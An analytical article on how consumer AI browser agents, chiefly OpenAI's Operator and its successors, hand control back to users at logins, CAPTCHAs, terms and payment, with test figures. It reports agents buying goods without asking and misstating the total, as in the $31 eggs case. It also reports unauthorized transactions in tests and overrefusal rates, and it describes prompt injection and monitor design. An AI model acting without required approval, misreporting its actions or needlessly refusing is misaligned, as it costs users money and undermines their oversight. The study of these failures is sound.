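# When consumer AI agents hand control back to the user: pauses at logins, CAPTCHAs, terms and payment, and whether they hold

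## What the stop points are and how a limit can be built

A consumer AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for its user on websites and in apps, while an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. If a user asks for a week's groceries, the agent opens the shop's site, fills a basket and goes to the checkout. The companies that sell these agents build them to hand control back to the user for signing in, proving that a human is present, accepting terms and paying. OpenAI launched its agent Operator in January 2025 and trained it to ask the user to take over for logins, CAPTCHAs and payment details. Google's and Anthropic's agents have their own limits.

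A step like this is a stop point. The rule that creates it, together with whatever enforces the rule, is a handoff limit. Some handoff limits are only behavior the model learned in training, while others are controls the model cannot override. The two kinds look much the same on screen until something goes wrong, because in both cases the agent pauses and a question appears.

### How a browser agent works

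The model inside an agent only proposes actions, and the application, meaning the ordinary software around the model, carries them out on the website. Google's developer documentation for the Gemini models describes a four-step loop. The application sends the model the user's request and a screenshot of the current page. The model replies with a proposed action, such as clicking at a certain point or typing some text. The application carries out that action. It then takes a new screenshot and sends it back, and the loop repeats until the task ends. OpenAI's agents work in much the same way. An earlier edition of OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, compares the surrounding software to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse".

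So the application can enforce a limit between the proposal and the act. It can inspect the proposed click, drop it, or show it to the user first.

The gap is harder to use when the model proposes several actions at once. For its GPT-6 Astra model, OpenAI recommends letting the model write short programs that operate the browser. A program could fill in a form, tick a box and press a button, and a check of the page afterwards would be too late to stop any of them. OpenAI therefore tells developers to enforce permissions inside the tools the program uses. If the model sends a list of actions instead, the application should halt before the first one that needs approval.

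### Four stop points in one grocery order

Suppose a user asks an agent to order groceries from a shop where she has never bought anything. Before it reaches the checkout, the agent searches for items and fills the basket, which carries little risk because a wrong item can still be removed.

The shop asks the user to create an account with an email address and a password. Stopping here mostly protects the user, who may use the same password elsewhere and whose account will soon hold her address. The shop also has an interest in knowing that the account belongs to a real customer. Signing in starts a session, a signed-in state that lets later actions go ahead without a password.

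The next stop point is the CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to tell people from automated programs. It protects the website, for instance against bulk sign-ups. The user gains little from it directly and would usually be glad to have the agent complete it.

The box for accepting the shop's terms is below the CAPTCHA. A stop here protects the user from agreeing to a contract she has not read, which may include a subscription. It also protects the merchant, who may later have to show that the customer really agreed.

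The last stop point is the card number, where most parties have something to lose. The user can lose money, the merchant can lose the goods if the payment is later reversed, and the bank has to work out whether its customer authorised the charge.

Google and OpenAI both publish advice for developers who build agents on their models, and they differ on how strict to be.

| Step | Whom the stop protects | OpenAI's guidance | Google's guidance |
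|---|---|---|---|
| Account or login | User, website | A clear go-ahead in the original request is enough for a login | Ask before any login; a separate policy restricts creating accounts |
| CAPTCHA | Website | Ask every time | Never solve it; ask the user |
| Terms | User, merchant | No specific entry | Never accept them; ask the user |
| Payment | User, merchant, bank | Ask every time | Ask before completing any purchase |

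Although the entry for terms is missing, OpenAI describes a confirmation before actions that create a legal commitment on its help page for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which runs on a remote machine. Google's sample instructions forbid the model to solve a CAPTCHA, then tell it to ask the user to confirm before doing so. The wording leaves unclear whether the agent may solve the CAPTCHA if the user agrees, and the answer depends on which kind of stop the developer intends.

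### Takeover, confirmation, watch mode and refusal

In a takeover, the user performs a step herself, such as typing a password, while the agent waits. The agent should not see what she types. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025), Operator did not collect or take screenshots of what users entered during a takeover. The user then returns control and the agent continues where it left off, although OpenAI warns that ChatGPT agent, Operator's successor, sometimes has to restart the run or ask again.

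With a confirmation, the agent does the work and the user decides whether it goes ahead. For example, the agent fills the basket, enters the delivery slot, and asks before it presses "place order". Google's sample instructions also place the question after the preparation and before the last irreversible click. For sensitive data, OpenAI requires the agent to ask earlier, before typing the data into a form, because it counts typing the data as sending it.

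A confirmation request also has to make the agent wait for an answer. The *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, an independent catalogue of agents, reports that ChatGPT agent can sometimes continue when it asks the user for feedback and gets none. If it can do this at one of the four steps, that step has no real stop point.

In watch mode, used on sensitive sites such as email, Operator paused when the user became inactive or left the page. The pause does not depend on what the agent is doing, and the agent may ask the user nothing while she is there. The idea is that she will see a mistake in time to step in, but this requires her to keep watching a task she wanted to hand off.

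When an agent refuses a task, the user has no way to approve it. OpenAI graded risky tasks and actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could undo it. Its *Operator System Card* (2025) describes barring the agent from some tasks altogether, such as buying and selling stocks. Refusals can also cover ordinary shopping. Anthropic lists making purchases, creating accounts and bypassing bot checks among the things its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, cannot do. Those limits would leave at least three of the four steps in the grocery order to the user.

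### Where a limit can sit

There are six places to put a limit, and they differ in what has to fail before the agent gets past.

Training the model is the most flexible way to build a limit. OpenAI trained Operator to prompt the user to take over at logins, payment details and CAPTCHAs, and a trained model can recognise a checkout page that no programmer saw. But if training is the only safeguard, one misjudgment can bypass the limit. For example, if the model mistakes "place order" for another "next" button, it proposes the click and the application carries it out.

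Developers can also put the rule in the instructions that the model receives before each task. Written rules are quick to change and easy for a person to inspect, but they still depend on the model's judgment. The model also receives these rules through the same input as the contents of the web page, so a model that gives the page too much weight can fail to follow the rule. According to OpenAI's guidance, instructions "complement these controls but do not replace them", where the controls are checks in the application and the environment around it.

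A monitor is a separate model or program that watches the agent and can pause it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a second model in Google's browser that reviews each proposed action and vetoes those that do not serve the user's goal. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* describes a similar classifier that compares upcoming actions with the user's original request. With a monitor in place, a wrong action goes through only if the agent proposes it and the monitor misses it. If each failed in one case in ten, both would fail in only one in a hundred, provided their mistakes were unrelated. But a page that fools the agent may also fool a monitor that reads the same page. For this reason, Chrome's second model sees only a summary of the proposed action and none of the raw web content, though this leaves it with less context.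 A veto based on the user's goal also would not by itself make the agent ask before paying, because if the user asked for groceries, buying them serves her goal.

Some monitors cannot stop anything on their own. When Anthropic's classifiers for developers flagged a suspicious screenshot, they steered the model towards asking the user, but the model itself still had to ask. Google's safety system can mark an action as needing confirmation, but the developer's application has to ask a person for it.

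Fixed rules in the product's code apply regardless of the model's output. Chrome compares addresses with a list of sensitive sites, such as banks, and asks the user before the agent visits one. One of OpenAI's sample programs is stricter. It allows only screenshots and a left click on a single control, and it checks the control's position again just before the click in case the page has moved. An agent can get past such rules only through a gap or a bug in the code, but gaps are easy to leave. Comparing an address with a list is simple to program, but recognizing that a grey button on an unfamiliar shop's site means "I accept the terms" is much harder. That requires a person or, usually, a model to read the page. Parker's wording reflects this difference. Chrome "will require" a confirmation before it visits a listed site, whereas the agent "will try to pause" before a purchase.

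Another option is to keep the password where the model cannot reach it. Chrome can sign in through Google's password manager after the user agrees, and the model has no direct access to the stored passwords. ChatGPT's cloud browser has a secure form for the same purpose. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work’s New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that what the user types there goes straight to the browser without the model seeing it. The password could leak only if the store released it to the wrong site or the user typed it somewhere else, such as the chat. This protects the password much better than the account, because once the agent is signed in, it can act inside the account without knowing the password.

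Finally, an outside party can set the limit. A website can turn the agent away, and a bank can ask its customer to approve a charge. A card network can replace the card number with a payment token that works only for one merchant, one amount or one period. The agent can proceed only if the outside system allows it, regardless of what the model outputs. But outside parties look after their own interests, and a shop that wants the sale may not care whether the customer was watching. OpenAI's cloud browser signs its requests so that websites can verify where they come from, but the signature cannot establish that the user agreed to anything.

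### What it means for a limit to hold

A handoff limit holds if the agent does not get past the stop point until the right person has performed the step, or has approved it knowing what it was. For the account, the terms and the payment, that person is the user. A CAPTCHA is meant to be solved by a human, so an agent that solves one still defeats the test, even with the user's approval. By the website's standard, the limit holds only if the agent hands the CAPTCHA to the user or refuses to solve it.

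A limit may also work against one kind of failure but not another. OpenAI sorted Operator's risks by who is at fault: a user who asks for something harmful, a model that makes a mistake, or a malicious website. For stop points, it helps to split users into two kinds, which gives four kinds of failure in total.

The model may not ask the user, even when nobody is acting maliciously. For example, a shop's button may read "create account and continue", with small print beside it saying that clicking accepts the terms, and the agent may treat the click as ordinary navigation. A monitor or a fixed rule can catch this if it recognises the step.

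A hostile page or message may mislead the agent through prompt injection. This is text that the agent wrongly treats as an instruction, such as a false claim that the user has already approved. OpenAI has a rule that instructions from a website can never authorise a sensitive action, but the model has to apply that rule to text written to fool it. Limits that do not depend on reading the page, such as a closed password store, are less vulnerable to this.

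A user may tell the agent to go on without pausing, for example by typing "Do the whole order and don't bother me." Whether skipping the pause is a failure depends on the step. OpenAI's guidance accepts advance approval for logging in to a site the user asked to visit, but the agent must ask again before a purchase. Google lets developers turn off some of its safety policies, though the system may still require confirmation. A refusal or a bank's own check would still stop the agent when an impatient user tells it to go on, but a rule that the user or developer can turn off will not.

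The user may also approve without checking, even when the agent stops as designed. OpenAI's help page asks users to check the website, the item, the price and the proposed action before they confirm, but few people will do all of that for every order. Better training for the model can't fix this. A clearer question might help, and a payment token with a spending cap would limit the loss.

### The cost of needless stops

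An agent that asked before every click would never miss a stop point, but it would be useless, because answering would take the user at least as long as buying the groceries herself. Even a reasonable set of rules can lead to too many questions. Google's sample instructions require the agent to ask at cookie banners, logins and file downloads as well as at the checkout, so on many sites an agent that followed them exactly would interrupt the user before it had put anything in the basket.

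Companies try to limit how many questions their agents ask. OpenAI tells developers to have the agent finish any safe work before asking, and to group several clearly defined actions into one question, but not vague future ones. Parker expects to tune Chrome's checks to "reduce unnecessary friction". Anthropic lets Claude in Chrome approve actions it judges safe, and offers a manual setting for users who would rather review everything.

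These measures make the agent more pleasant to use, but they also return part of the decision to a model, which has to judge which questions are safe enough to skip. If the questions are left in, a user who has said yes nine times in a row may not read the tenth. A test of a handoff limit therefore has to count both how often the agent went ahead when it should have stopped and how often it stopped unnecessarily.

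## January to June 2025: the pauses built into OpenAI's Operator

On 22 October 2024, three months before OpenAI launched Operator, Anthropic released "computer use", an experimental feature that let developers have its Claude 3.5 Sonnet model operate a computer. Anthropic left most of the pauses for developers to build. Simon Willison (2024), in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, pointed out the same day that developers had to provide the computer and the software around the model. A user would see a question before a payment only if the developer's software displayed one or the model generated one unprompted.

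Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) describes computer use as "at times cumbersome and error-prone" and encourages developers to begin with low-risk tasks. Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model* reports that while staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording, and all the footage was lost.

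In a March 2025 edition of its documentation, Anthropic advised developers to avoid giving the model account login information and to have a human confirm financial transactions and anything that needs "affirmative consent", such as accepting cookies or agreeing to terms of service. Further down the same page, it explained how to put a username and password into the model's instructions if the model has to log in, and warned that this increases the risk from prompt injection. A developer in a hurry could easily follow those instructions without taking the precautions. Anthropic itself restricted Claude's ability to create social media accounts, and used classifiers to steer the model towards asking the user when a screenshot seemed to contain a prompt injection. For ordinary logins, payments and terms, it gave developers only advice, and the list was still nearly the same in May 2026.

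### How OpenAI decided where Operator should stop

ITPro's *OpenAI unveils its Operator agent to help users automate tasks* recounts that Google and Microsoft also previewed agents in late 2024. OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month. OpenAI ran the browser on its own machines, so it controlled the model, the software around the model and the browser, and could build limits into any of them.

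When OpenAI graded risks by severity and reversibility, it separated tasks from actions. A task is what the user wants, such as a new pair of shoes, and actions are the steps towards it: searching for shoes, going to the checkout and completing the purchase. Buying the wrong shoes is a nuisance, so OpenAI allowed the task but put a safeguard on the purchase. Trading stocks can do much more damage, so OpenAI ruled out the whole task.

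This produced four kinds of pause or refusal, which OpenAI built in different ways.

| Limit | Where it applied | How OpenAI built it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Passwords, card details, CAPTCHAs | Training to make the model ask; software to stop the screenshots |
| Confirmation | Placing orders, sending emails, deleting calendar events | Training |
| Watch mode | Email and other sensitive sites | Product code |
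| Refusal | Bank transactions, stock trades, high-stakes decisions such as one on a job application | Training |

The last column is partly an inference from OpenAI's wording. In *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), a research post about the model behind Operator, OpenAI writes that it trained the model to ask for confirmation and that the model will decline banking transactions. For watch mode, it writes that Operator, the product, requires the user's supervision. OpenAI's launch post instead lists watch mode among the things Operator "is trained" to do, but training alone could hardly produce this pause. The model works from screenshots of a remote browser, which don't show whether the user has left, so other software has to detect that. The surrounding software also takes the screenshots, so it has to carry out the promise not to take any during a takeover.

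OpenAI also used two safeguards outside the model. It blocked many gambling sites and drug and gun retailers, and it ran a monitor that paused Operator when the screen contained suspicious text. Willison described one such pause, in which the user had to choose "Mark safe and resume" before Operator would continue. In testing, the monitor flagged only 46 of 13,704 harmless screens. But it was designed to detect hostile content, which an ordinary checkout page doesn't contain. The main safeguard against a mistake by the model during an ordinary purchase was therefore the confirmation that the model was trained to request.

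### What the instructions may have added

OpenAI may also have included some of these rules in the model's written instructions. A web page titled *OpenAI Operator System Prompt* reproduces what it presents as the instructions the model received before each task, with 24 January 2025 as the current date. The text closely matches OpenAI's public description, but the page doesn't explain how it was obtained, so it remains unconfirmed. According to this copy, the model should not ask for credentials or payment methods unless "absolutely necessary", and should then have the user enter them in takeover mode.

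Under the copy's more specific rules on confirmations, the model should ask before the final step of any task with effects outside the browser. A further line reads: "Do not confirm before adding items to a cart, or other intermediate steps." This sensibly avoids needless questions, but the model has to know which step is final, and at some shops a "continue" button places the order. The copy has no separate rule for ticking a box to accept terms, which would usually count as an intermediate step.

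If the text is genuine, OpenAI backed up the training with written instructions, though both relied on the same model to recognise the checkout. The text contains no rule against bank transfers or stock trades, so Operator's refusals to make them would have depended on training.

OpenAI evidently expected that instructions could make the model ask for confirmation less often. Its research post shows the model working through OSWorld, a standard test of computer skills, after a prompt that includes the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation." This was on a test machine, where a mistake could hurt nobody, and it doesn't establish that Operator would have obeyed the same request from a customer.

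### The test on 100 tasks

Before launch, OpenAI measured how often the model made mistakes without any of these safeguards. It ran the model on 100 prompts resembling what it expected customers to ask for, such as purchases and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Someone could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe:

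- The model sent an email to the wrong recipient.
- In two cases, it removed labels from emails in bulk when it should not have.
- It set a reminder for the user to take medication on the wrong date.
- It ordered the wrong item from a food delivery service.

Five serious errors in 100 tasks is a high rate for something people might use every day, but it is a rough estimate. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, even if the prompts matched real use. Only one of the five errors involved buying anything, so the test gives little information about checkouts.

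OpenAI then reported that confirmations reduced the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. If the reduction applied evenly, the five serious errors would fall to a rate of one in every 200 tasks. A customer who gave Operator one task a day would see about two serious errors a year, instead of one every three weeks or so.

The 90% reduction is harder to interpret than the error counts because OpenAI doesn't explain how it calculated the figure. A confirmation prevents harm only if the agent asks for it and the user notices the mistake. In OpenAI's separate test of confirmations, the model asked in 92% of the cases where it should have. At that rate, users would have to catch about 98% of the mistakes they were asked to confirm to achieve a 90% reduction. If they caught half, the reduction would be 46%.

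Some of the five errors would be easy to catch. A user who sees the wrong name on an email will probably stop it. The medication reminder is harder, since the question might look reasonable except for one digit in the date. For the bulk label changes, the user might have to search a long list of messages for the ones that don't belong. So the 90% looks more like a best case, with an attentive user, than a forecast for people busy with something else.

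OpenAI trained Operator to refuse the riskiest tasks, such as banking transactions, rather than rely on the user's attention. On a set of artificially generated requests, Operator refused 94% of the high-risk tasks it should have refused. This is a good result for a trained behavior, but a fixed block on transfers would not normally let 6% through. Other safeguards could still stop some of the rest. For example, watch mode covered financial sites, and the model might ask for confirmation before sending money.

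### The $31 eggs

In February 2025 Operator made a purchase without confirmation. Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist, described it in The Washington Post's *I let ChatGPT's new 'agent' manage my life* (2025). He had asked Operator to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and had given it his address and access to his grocery delivery accounts, without thinking about the credit cards saved there.

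Operator first found eggs for $5.99 at a shop called Mercato, which had a $20 minimum order. Fowler said it could add more eggs to check the final price. Operator moved on to Instacart instead, and he walked away from his computer. A few minutes later his credit card app alerted him to a purchase. Operator had bought a dozen eggs for $13.19, which came to $31.43 with a tip, delivery and other fees. It told him about the order afterwards but gave the wrong total, $19.68.

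By Fowler's account, Operator never asked for permission. OpenAI told him it had made a mistake and fallen short of its safeguards. The company said it was examining "why Operator occasionally doesn't send confirmations", which suggests his was not the only case. It also promised to make confirmation requirements stricter and to better detect ambiguous situations in which the model should ask.

The layer that failed was the trained confirmation. The other safeguards either did not apply or did not help:

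- **Takeover** protected Fowler's password, but once he had signed in, Instacart already had his card. Operator had no card number to request, so the stop point for payment details never came up.
- **Watch mode** did not stop the order although Fowler had left. OpenAI's examples of sites that needed supervision were email and financial services, so a grocery shop was probably not on the list.
- **Refusal** was not meant for groceries.
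- **The monitor** looked for suspicious content, and nothing in Fowler's account suggests that Instacart's pages contained any.

Fowler's bank let the charge through, and the alert arrived only after the purchase. So only a single judgment by the model could have kept a request for prices from becoming a real order. On launch day, Willison had advised users to give Operator their payment details only once it reached the checkout, and to wipe the session straight afterwards. That would limit what the agent could spend later, but only if the shop did not already have a card on file.

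The case also shows a weakness in the estimate of a 90% reduction. The original mistake and the missing question can have the same cause, so they may occur together more often than two separate failures would. If a model misreads "find" as "buy", it may also treat the purchase as already approved. OpenAI did not publish a cause, but its promise to detect ambiguous requests fits this explanation. If this explanation is right, the model is most likely to skip confirmations in the cases where users need them.

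Even a confirmation might have misled Fowler, because Operator might have quoted the wrong total. The total it reported was nearly $12 too low, probably because the checkout page obscured some of the fees. It had made a similar mistake on the website of his internet provider, Comcast, where it missed a minus sign and offered him a plan for $13 a month when the page showed a saving of $13. Fowler caught that error only because he looked at the browser window.

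All this comes from one customer's account, though OpenAI accepted the main point. The NZ Herald reprinted the column, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* lists the purchase, but neither adds another first-hand account. One case can't show how often Operator skipped a confirmation, but it does show that the safeguard could fail on an ordinary website with no attacker involved.

### Why more pauses were not an easy fix

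Some early users thought Operator already needed too much of their time, which is a drawback to making it stop more often in response to the eggs. Futurism related that a Bloomberg reporter found it needed a "lot of adult supervision", and Fowler himself counted the constant pauses for information among its biggest limitations. In another article, Futurism argued that asking for permission undercut the idea of an agent that acts on the user's behalf, and that users might have to sit and watch it work slowly through a task.

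These impressions come from a handful of people, and they mix the problem of the pauses with the problem that Operator was slow and made mistakes. A user who only had to type a password and approve an order could do something else in between, and the agent would still save her time. But she could not safely leave Operator alone, because it was slow and made mistakes. In trials published by OpenAI, Operator correctly created a grocery list in a to-do app in all ten attempts. It found a concert hall in London in eight attempts out of ten when given detailed hints about using the website, but in only three out of ten with a less detailed request. Few customers would know in advance which hints a website required. Yash Kumar, who worked on new products at OpenAI, told AARP that Operator could do a lot of things but "also fails miserably at a lot of things".

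One user quoted by Futurism complained that Operator was "simply too slow" and that it failed to ask for help "when it clearly needed to". The problem is where the pauses fall, so changing only their number won't solve it. A fixed rule for payments would have been a more targeted response to the egg purchase. It would have added at most one question per order, provided the software could recognise the button that places the order.

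### The May 2025 update

On 23 May 2025, OpenAI replaced the GPT-4o-based version of Operator with one based on the newer o3, though developers who used the model through the API stayed on the old version. In an addendum to the o3 system card, OpenAI (2025) said it had trained the new version on additional safety data, including examples of when to ask for confirmation and when to refuse. The safeguards around the model kept the same basic design.

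The clearest improvement was in overrefusals, where the agent declines a request it should have accepted. OpenAI had deliberately made Operator cautious in January, and its overrefusal rate in OpenAI's test of agent tasks was 30%. With o3, the rate fell to 13%. Meanwhile, refusals of harmful requests rose from 97% to 100% for both illicit activities and prohibited financial activities, and stayed at 100% for searches for sensitive personal data. On these tests, the new model was better at telling acceptable tasks from harmful ones, not simply less likely to refuse any request.

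An overrefusal rate of 0.13 meant that Operator wrongly declined about one in eight harmless requests in the test set. A customer's requests probably differed from those in the set, because developers usually fill such sets with harmless requests that look suspicious, and a weekly grocery order does not look suspicious. OpenAI did not describe the set in the addendum.

The update also addressed the kind of failure Fowler had reported. Confirmation recall rose only slightly overall, but the new model asked before every financial transaction in the test set. That is encouraging, although OpenAI did not say how many transactions the set included, or whether any began with a request only to compare prices. Whether Operator asked before a purchase still depended on the model's training. OpenAI also gave no figure for needless confirmations. These interrupt a task, whereas an overrefusal ends it,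 so the drop in overrefusal from 0.30 to 0.13 doesn't show whether Operator had become less tiring to supervise.

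## July 2025 to 2026: how often agents ask before acting

On 17 July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which took over Operator's work. Like Operator, it could use a browser, but it could also run programs and read from connected apps such as Google Drive. The AI Agent Index lists it on the $20-a-month Plus plan as well as the $200 Pro plan, so many more people could now let an agent handle their email or shopping unsupervised. The main safeguard against mistakes was still that the model was trained to ask before it finished anything with outside effects.

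OpenAI has published scores for this behavior since Operator's launch. The scores come from the company's own tests, so they can show how its models changed but not how those models compare with Google's or Anthropic's.

### What confirmation recall measures

OpenAI tested Operator on 607 tasks from 20 categories of risky action to measure its confirmation recall, the share of cases needing a confirmation in which the agent asks for one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user tells Operator to delete every email under a certain label. Operator selects the emails and then asks whether to go ahead. Deleting them without asking would be a miss. Operator averaged 92%, or about 49 misses if every task counted equally.

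An agent that asked before every click would reach 100% recall, so a high score doesn't require good judgment. OpenAI gives no count of needless questions alongside its recall scores, though it does seem to regard such questions as a problem. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) includes "requesting unnecessary confirmations" among the deceptive behaviors the company tracked in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI also warns developers that the later GPT-6 Astra is more likely to ask the user a question and may stop when the user expects it to continue.

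The score also depends on OpenAI's own list of risky actions. If the list leaves out a step, such as ticking a box to accept a shop's terms, the agent can take that step without asking and its score won't drop.

### ChatGPT agent and the two Operators

In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the new agent's recall falls between those of the two Operator versions.

| Measure | Operator (GPT-4o) | Operator (o3) | ChatGPT agent |
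|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation recall, as first published | 92% | 94% | 91.0% |
| Confirmation recall, as published in July 2025 | 90.8% | 92.1% | 91.0% |
| Refusal of high-stakes financial tasks, July 2025 | 92% | 98% | 89% |

The July figures are the fairer comparison because OpenAI reports all three agents together. Both Operators scored between one and two points lower in July than they had at first, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. It may have changed the test, or the models' behavior may have varied slightly between runs. With 607 tasks, chance alone can easily move a score of 92% by two points in either direction, so there is no good evidence that any of the three agents asked more reliably than the others.

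OpenAI also considers the 91.0% too low because "a large fraction of the failures are false negatives", meaning that the test counted many passes as failures. OpenAI doesn't say how large the fraction was, but if it was half, the real figure would be 95.5%. The same flaw may well have lowered the Operators' scores too, in which case it would make little difference to the comparison.

OpenAI scored the most serious actions separately. ChatGPT agent asked before 100.0% of financial transactions, 100.0% of permission changes (such as who can open a document in cloud storage) and 99.9% of high-stakes messages. The cases where it didn't ask, which brought the score down to 91.0%, therefore probably involved less serious actions.

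### How much a score of 100% proves

OpenAI doesn't say how many cases are behind the two perfect scores, so it is hard to tell how reliable the agent is. If the agent fails to ask with probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This is about 5% when p is 3/n, so a miss rate as high as 3/n is still just plausible after n trials with no misses. That rate is 10% for 30 trials, 1% for 300 and 0.1% for 3,000.

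OpenAI does give the number of trials for one of its other tests. ChatGPT agent passed all eight tasks in which it might have shared sensitive data by mistake. With so few trials, the exact limit is slightly lower than 3/n, but the agent could still fail in as many as 31% of such tasks.

The 99.9% score is more informative than the 100% because it implies a minimum number of trials. One miss in n trials lowers the score by 1/n, so a score can round to 99.9% only if there were at least 667 trials. If OpenAI ran as many trials on financial transactions, having no misses would put the true miss rate below about 0.45%. That would be a strong result, though weaker evidence if the trials repeated a few tasks instead of covering many different ones. When discussing Operator's refusals, OpenAI cautioned that a score of 100% in a test doesn't guarantee the same performance in real use.

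### More high-stakes requests got past the refusal

ChatGPT agent did worse on tasks it was supposed to decline altogether. It refused 89% of high-stakes financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, while the o3 version of Operator had refused 98%. OpenAI reports a 97% refusal rate for prohibited activities such as gambling.

OpenAI does not explain the drop or report the number of requests. Chance would rarely produce a nine-point gap with 100 requests per model, but it could with 40.

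A transfer that the agent fails to refuse may still be stopped, because the agent should ask the user before completing it. If the agent is logged in to a bank, watch mode should also pause it when the user leaves, and this now applies for the rest of the task. But both safeguards rely on the user to catch the problem, which the refusal was meant to avoid.

As with Operator, ordinary tasks had fewer safeguards beyond the model itself. As protection against the agent failing to ask, OpenAI listed only the confirmations and watch mode, which it again limited to sensitive settings.

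### March 2026: from a trained rule to a written policy

Until early 2026, OpenAI trained its models to follow a single confirmation policy, so changing the policy required retraining. For instance, OpenAI released a retrained version of Operator about three months after the agent spent $31 on eggs without asking. With GPT-5.4, OpenAI instead trained the model to read a confirmation policy and follow it.

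OpenAI writes the part of the policy that covers high-risk actions on its whole platform, and developers who build on the model can add their own part. The model is supposed to rank OpenAI's instructions above the developer's, and the developer's above the user's. In ChatGPT, OpenAI includes the policy in the text the model receives before it starts.

This makes a mistake in the policy much quicker to fix. OpenAI used this in September 2026 with dots, a line of always-on agents that each have a cloud computer and browser and can work on recurring tasks. Before the launch, testers tried to trick dots into disclosing data or going beyond the user's instructions, and they found weaknesses in how the agents handled sensitive disclosures and asked for confirmation. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company changed the written policy and retested selected scenarios. The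 new wording fixed the problems in those scenarios, including some where the user had told the agent never to ask for permission.

It also changes who decides when the agent has to stop. Previously, only OpenAI did. Now a travel company could make its booking agent ask before reserving a seat, while a shop might let its agent place small repeat orders without asking, if OpenAI's policy allows that. A customer who uses both agents may not notice that they follow different rules. Employers may also have some control. Collab365's *GPT-6 Astra turns computer use into an admin decision* mentions controls for businesses over when a person must confirm a consequential action.

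Users had less influence. In March 2026 OpenAI wrote that the new design would let users adjust the policy themselves, for example to make it stricter, but that it wasn't launching this option yet. When it described the design's benefits again in April and July, it mentioned only that OpenAI could update the policy and that developers could customize it.

OpenAI's published recall scores are also harder to apply when a developer rewrites the policy. They don't cover every version a developer might write, so the resulting agent may have a recall that nobody has measured.

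### The 2026 scores

OpenAI introduced a new version of the test with GPT-5.4 and also ran it on two earlier models. Results from the new version can be compared with each other but not with the 2025 series. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) added one model in April, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) added three in July: Sol, the most capable; Terra, which costs less; and Luna, the fastest and cheapest.

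| Model | Financial transactions | High-stakes messages | General confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The general score has hardly moved. These models improved a lot at other things, but each still missed 6% to 9% of the ordinary confirmations. Some of the remaining misses may be errors in the test, as in 2025, although OpenAI called the new version an improvement and didn't repeat the earlier caveat.

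For financial transactions, Sol and Terra scored lower than the three previous general-purpose models. A score of 0.98 means the model failed to ask in roughly one case in 50. OpenAI again leaves out the number of trials, so the lower scores could be due to chance. If every model faced the same trials, the 0.99 for GPT-5.3-Codex implies that there were at least 67. With 100 trials, the difference between GPT-5.5 and Sol would be at most two failures to ask. The cheapest model in the family scored 1.00, which also suggests that the differences are noise.

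In separate tests on coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended, though the rates were low. The same tendency might appear at a checkout, which is one reason to take the drop a little more seriously.

These results stayed relevant after OpenAI updated Sol and Luna for ordinary chats in August, because it kept the July versions in ChatGPT Work, which replaced ChatGPT agent, and in its coding tool Codex.

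### What happens without the policy

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published a more revealing test that counted bad outcomes rather than questions. The models worked in realistic email, messaging, browsing, project management and sales applications. OpenAI designed the tasks to invite mistakes, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models once without the confirmation policy and once with it, as users have it by default.

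| Model | Unauthorized transactions without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 24.6% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 38.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 4.3% |

For the GPT-5.6 models, most of the protection came from the written policy. Without it, Sol made an unauthorized transaction in more than a third of cases, and the policy cut that rate by about 80%. Astra's rate was already much lower without the policy, so adding it reduced the rate by only about 37%. This suggests OpenAI trained more of the caution into Astra itself, which would help if a developer wrote a weak policy.

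Even with the policy, Sol made unauthorized transactions in 7.4% of cases here, although it asked before 98% of the financial transactions in the recall test. The two figures measure different things, but the difficulty of the tasks probably explains much of the gap. The model only has to recognise the checkout when the instructions clearly lead to a purchase, but when they are ambiguous it also has to detect that the user may not have approved the purchase. Operator seems to have missed this when it bought the eggs.

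OpenAI designed these tasks to provoke mistakes, so customers shouldn't expect one purchase in 14 to be unauthorized in ordinary use. The results are more useful for comparing models and for judging how much effect a policy can have.

Other kinds of harm followed a similar pattern for Sol. For example, unauthorized messages to outsiders fell from 12.9% to 8.4%. The policy made little difference overall for Astra. Its combined rate of bad outcomes fell from 3.4% to 3.0%, while data leaks rose from 4.3% to 4.5%. A rule about asking can't help much when the model fails to identify an action that requires it to ask.

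### How misses add up

Even at a recall of 92%, missed confirmations add up, because many tasks need more than one and people use agents repeatedly. If an agent has the same probability r of asking for each required confirmation, and misses are independent, it will miss at least one of k confirmations with probability 1 − r^k. For a task with five required confirmations and a recall of 92%, this is 1 − 0.92^5, or about 34%.

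| Recall | 5 confirmations | 20 confirmations | 100 confirmations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 34% | 81% | over 99% |
| 94% | 27% | 71% | over 99% |
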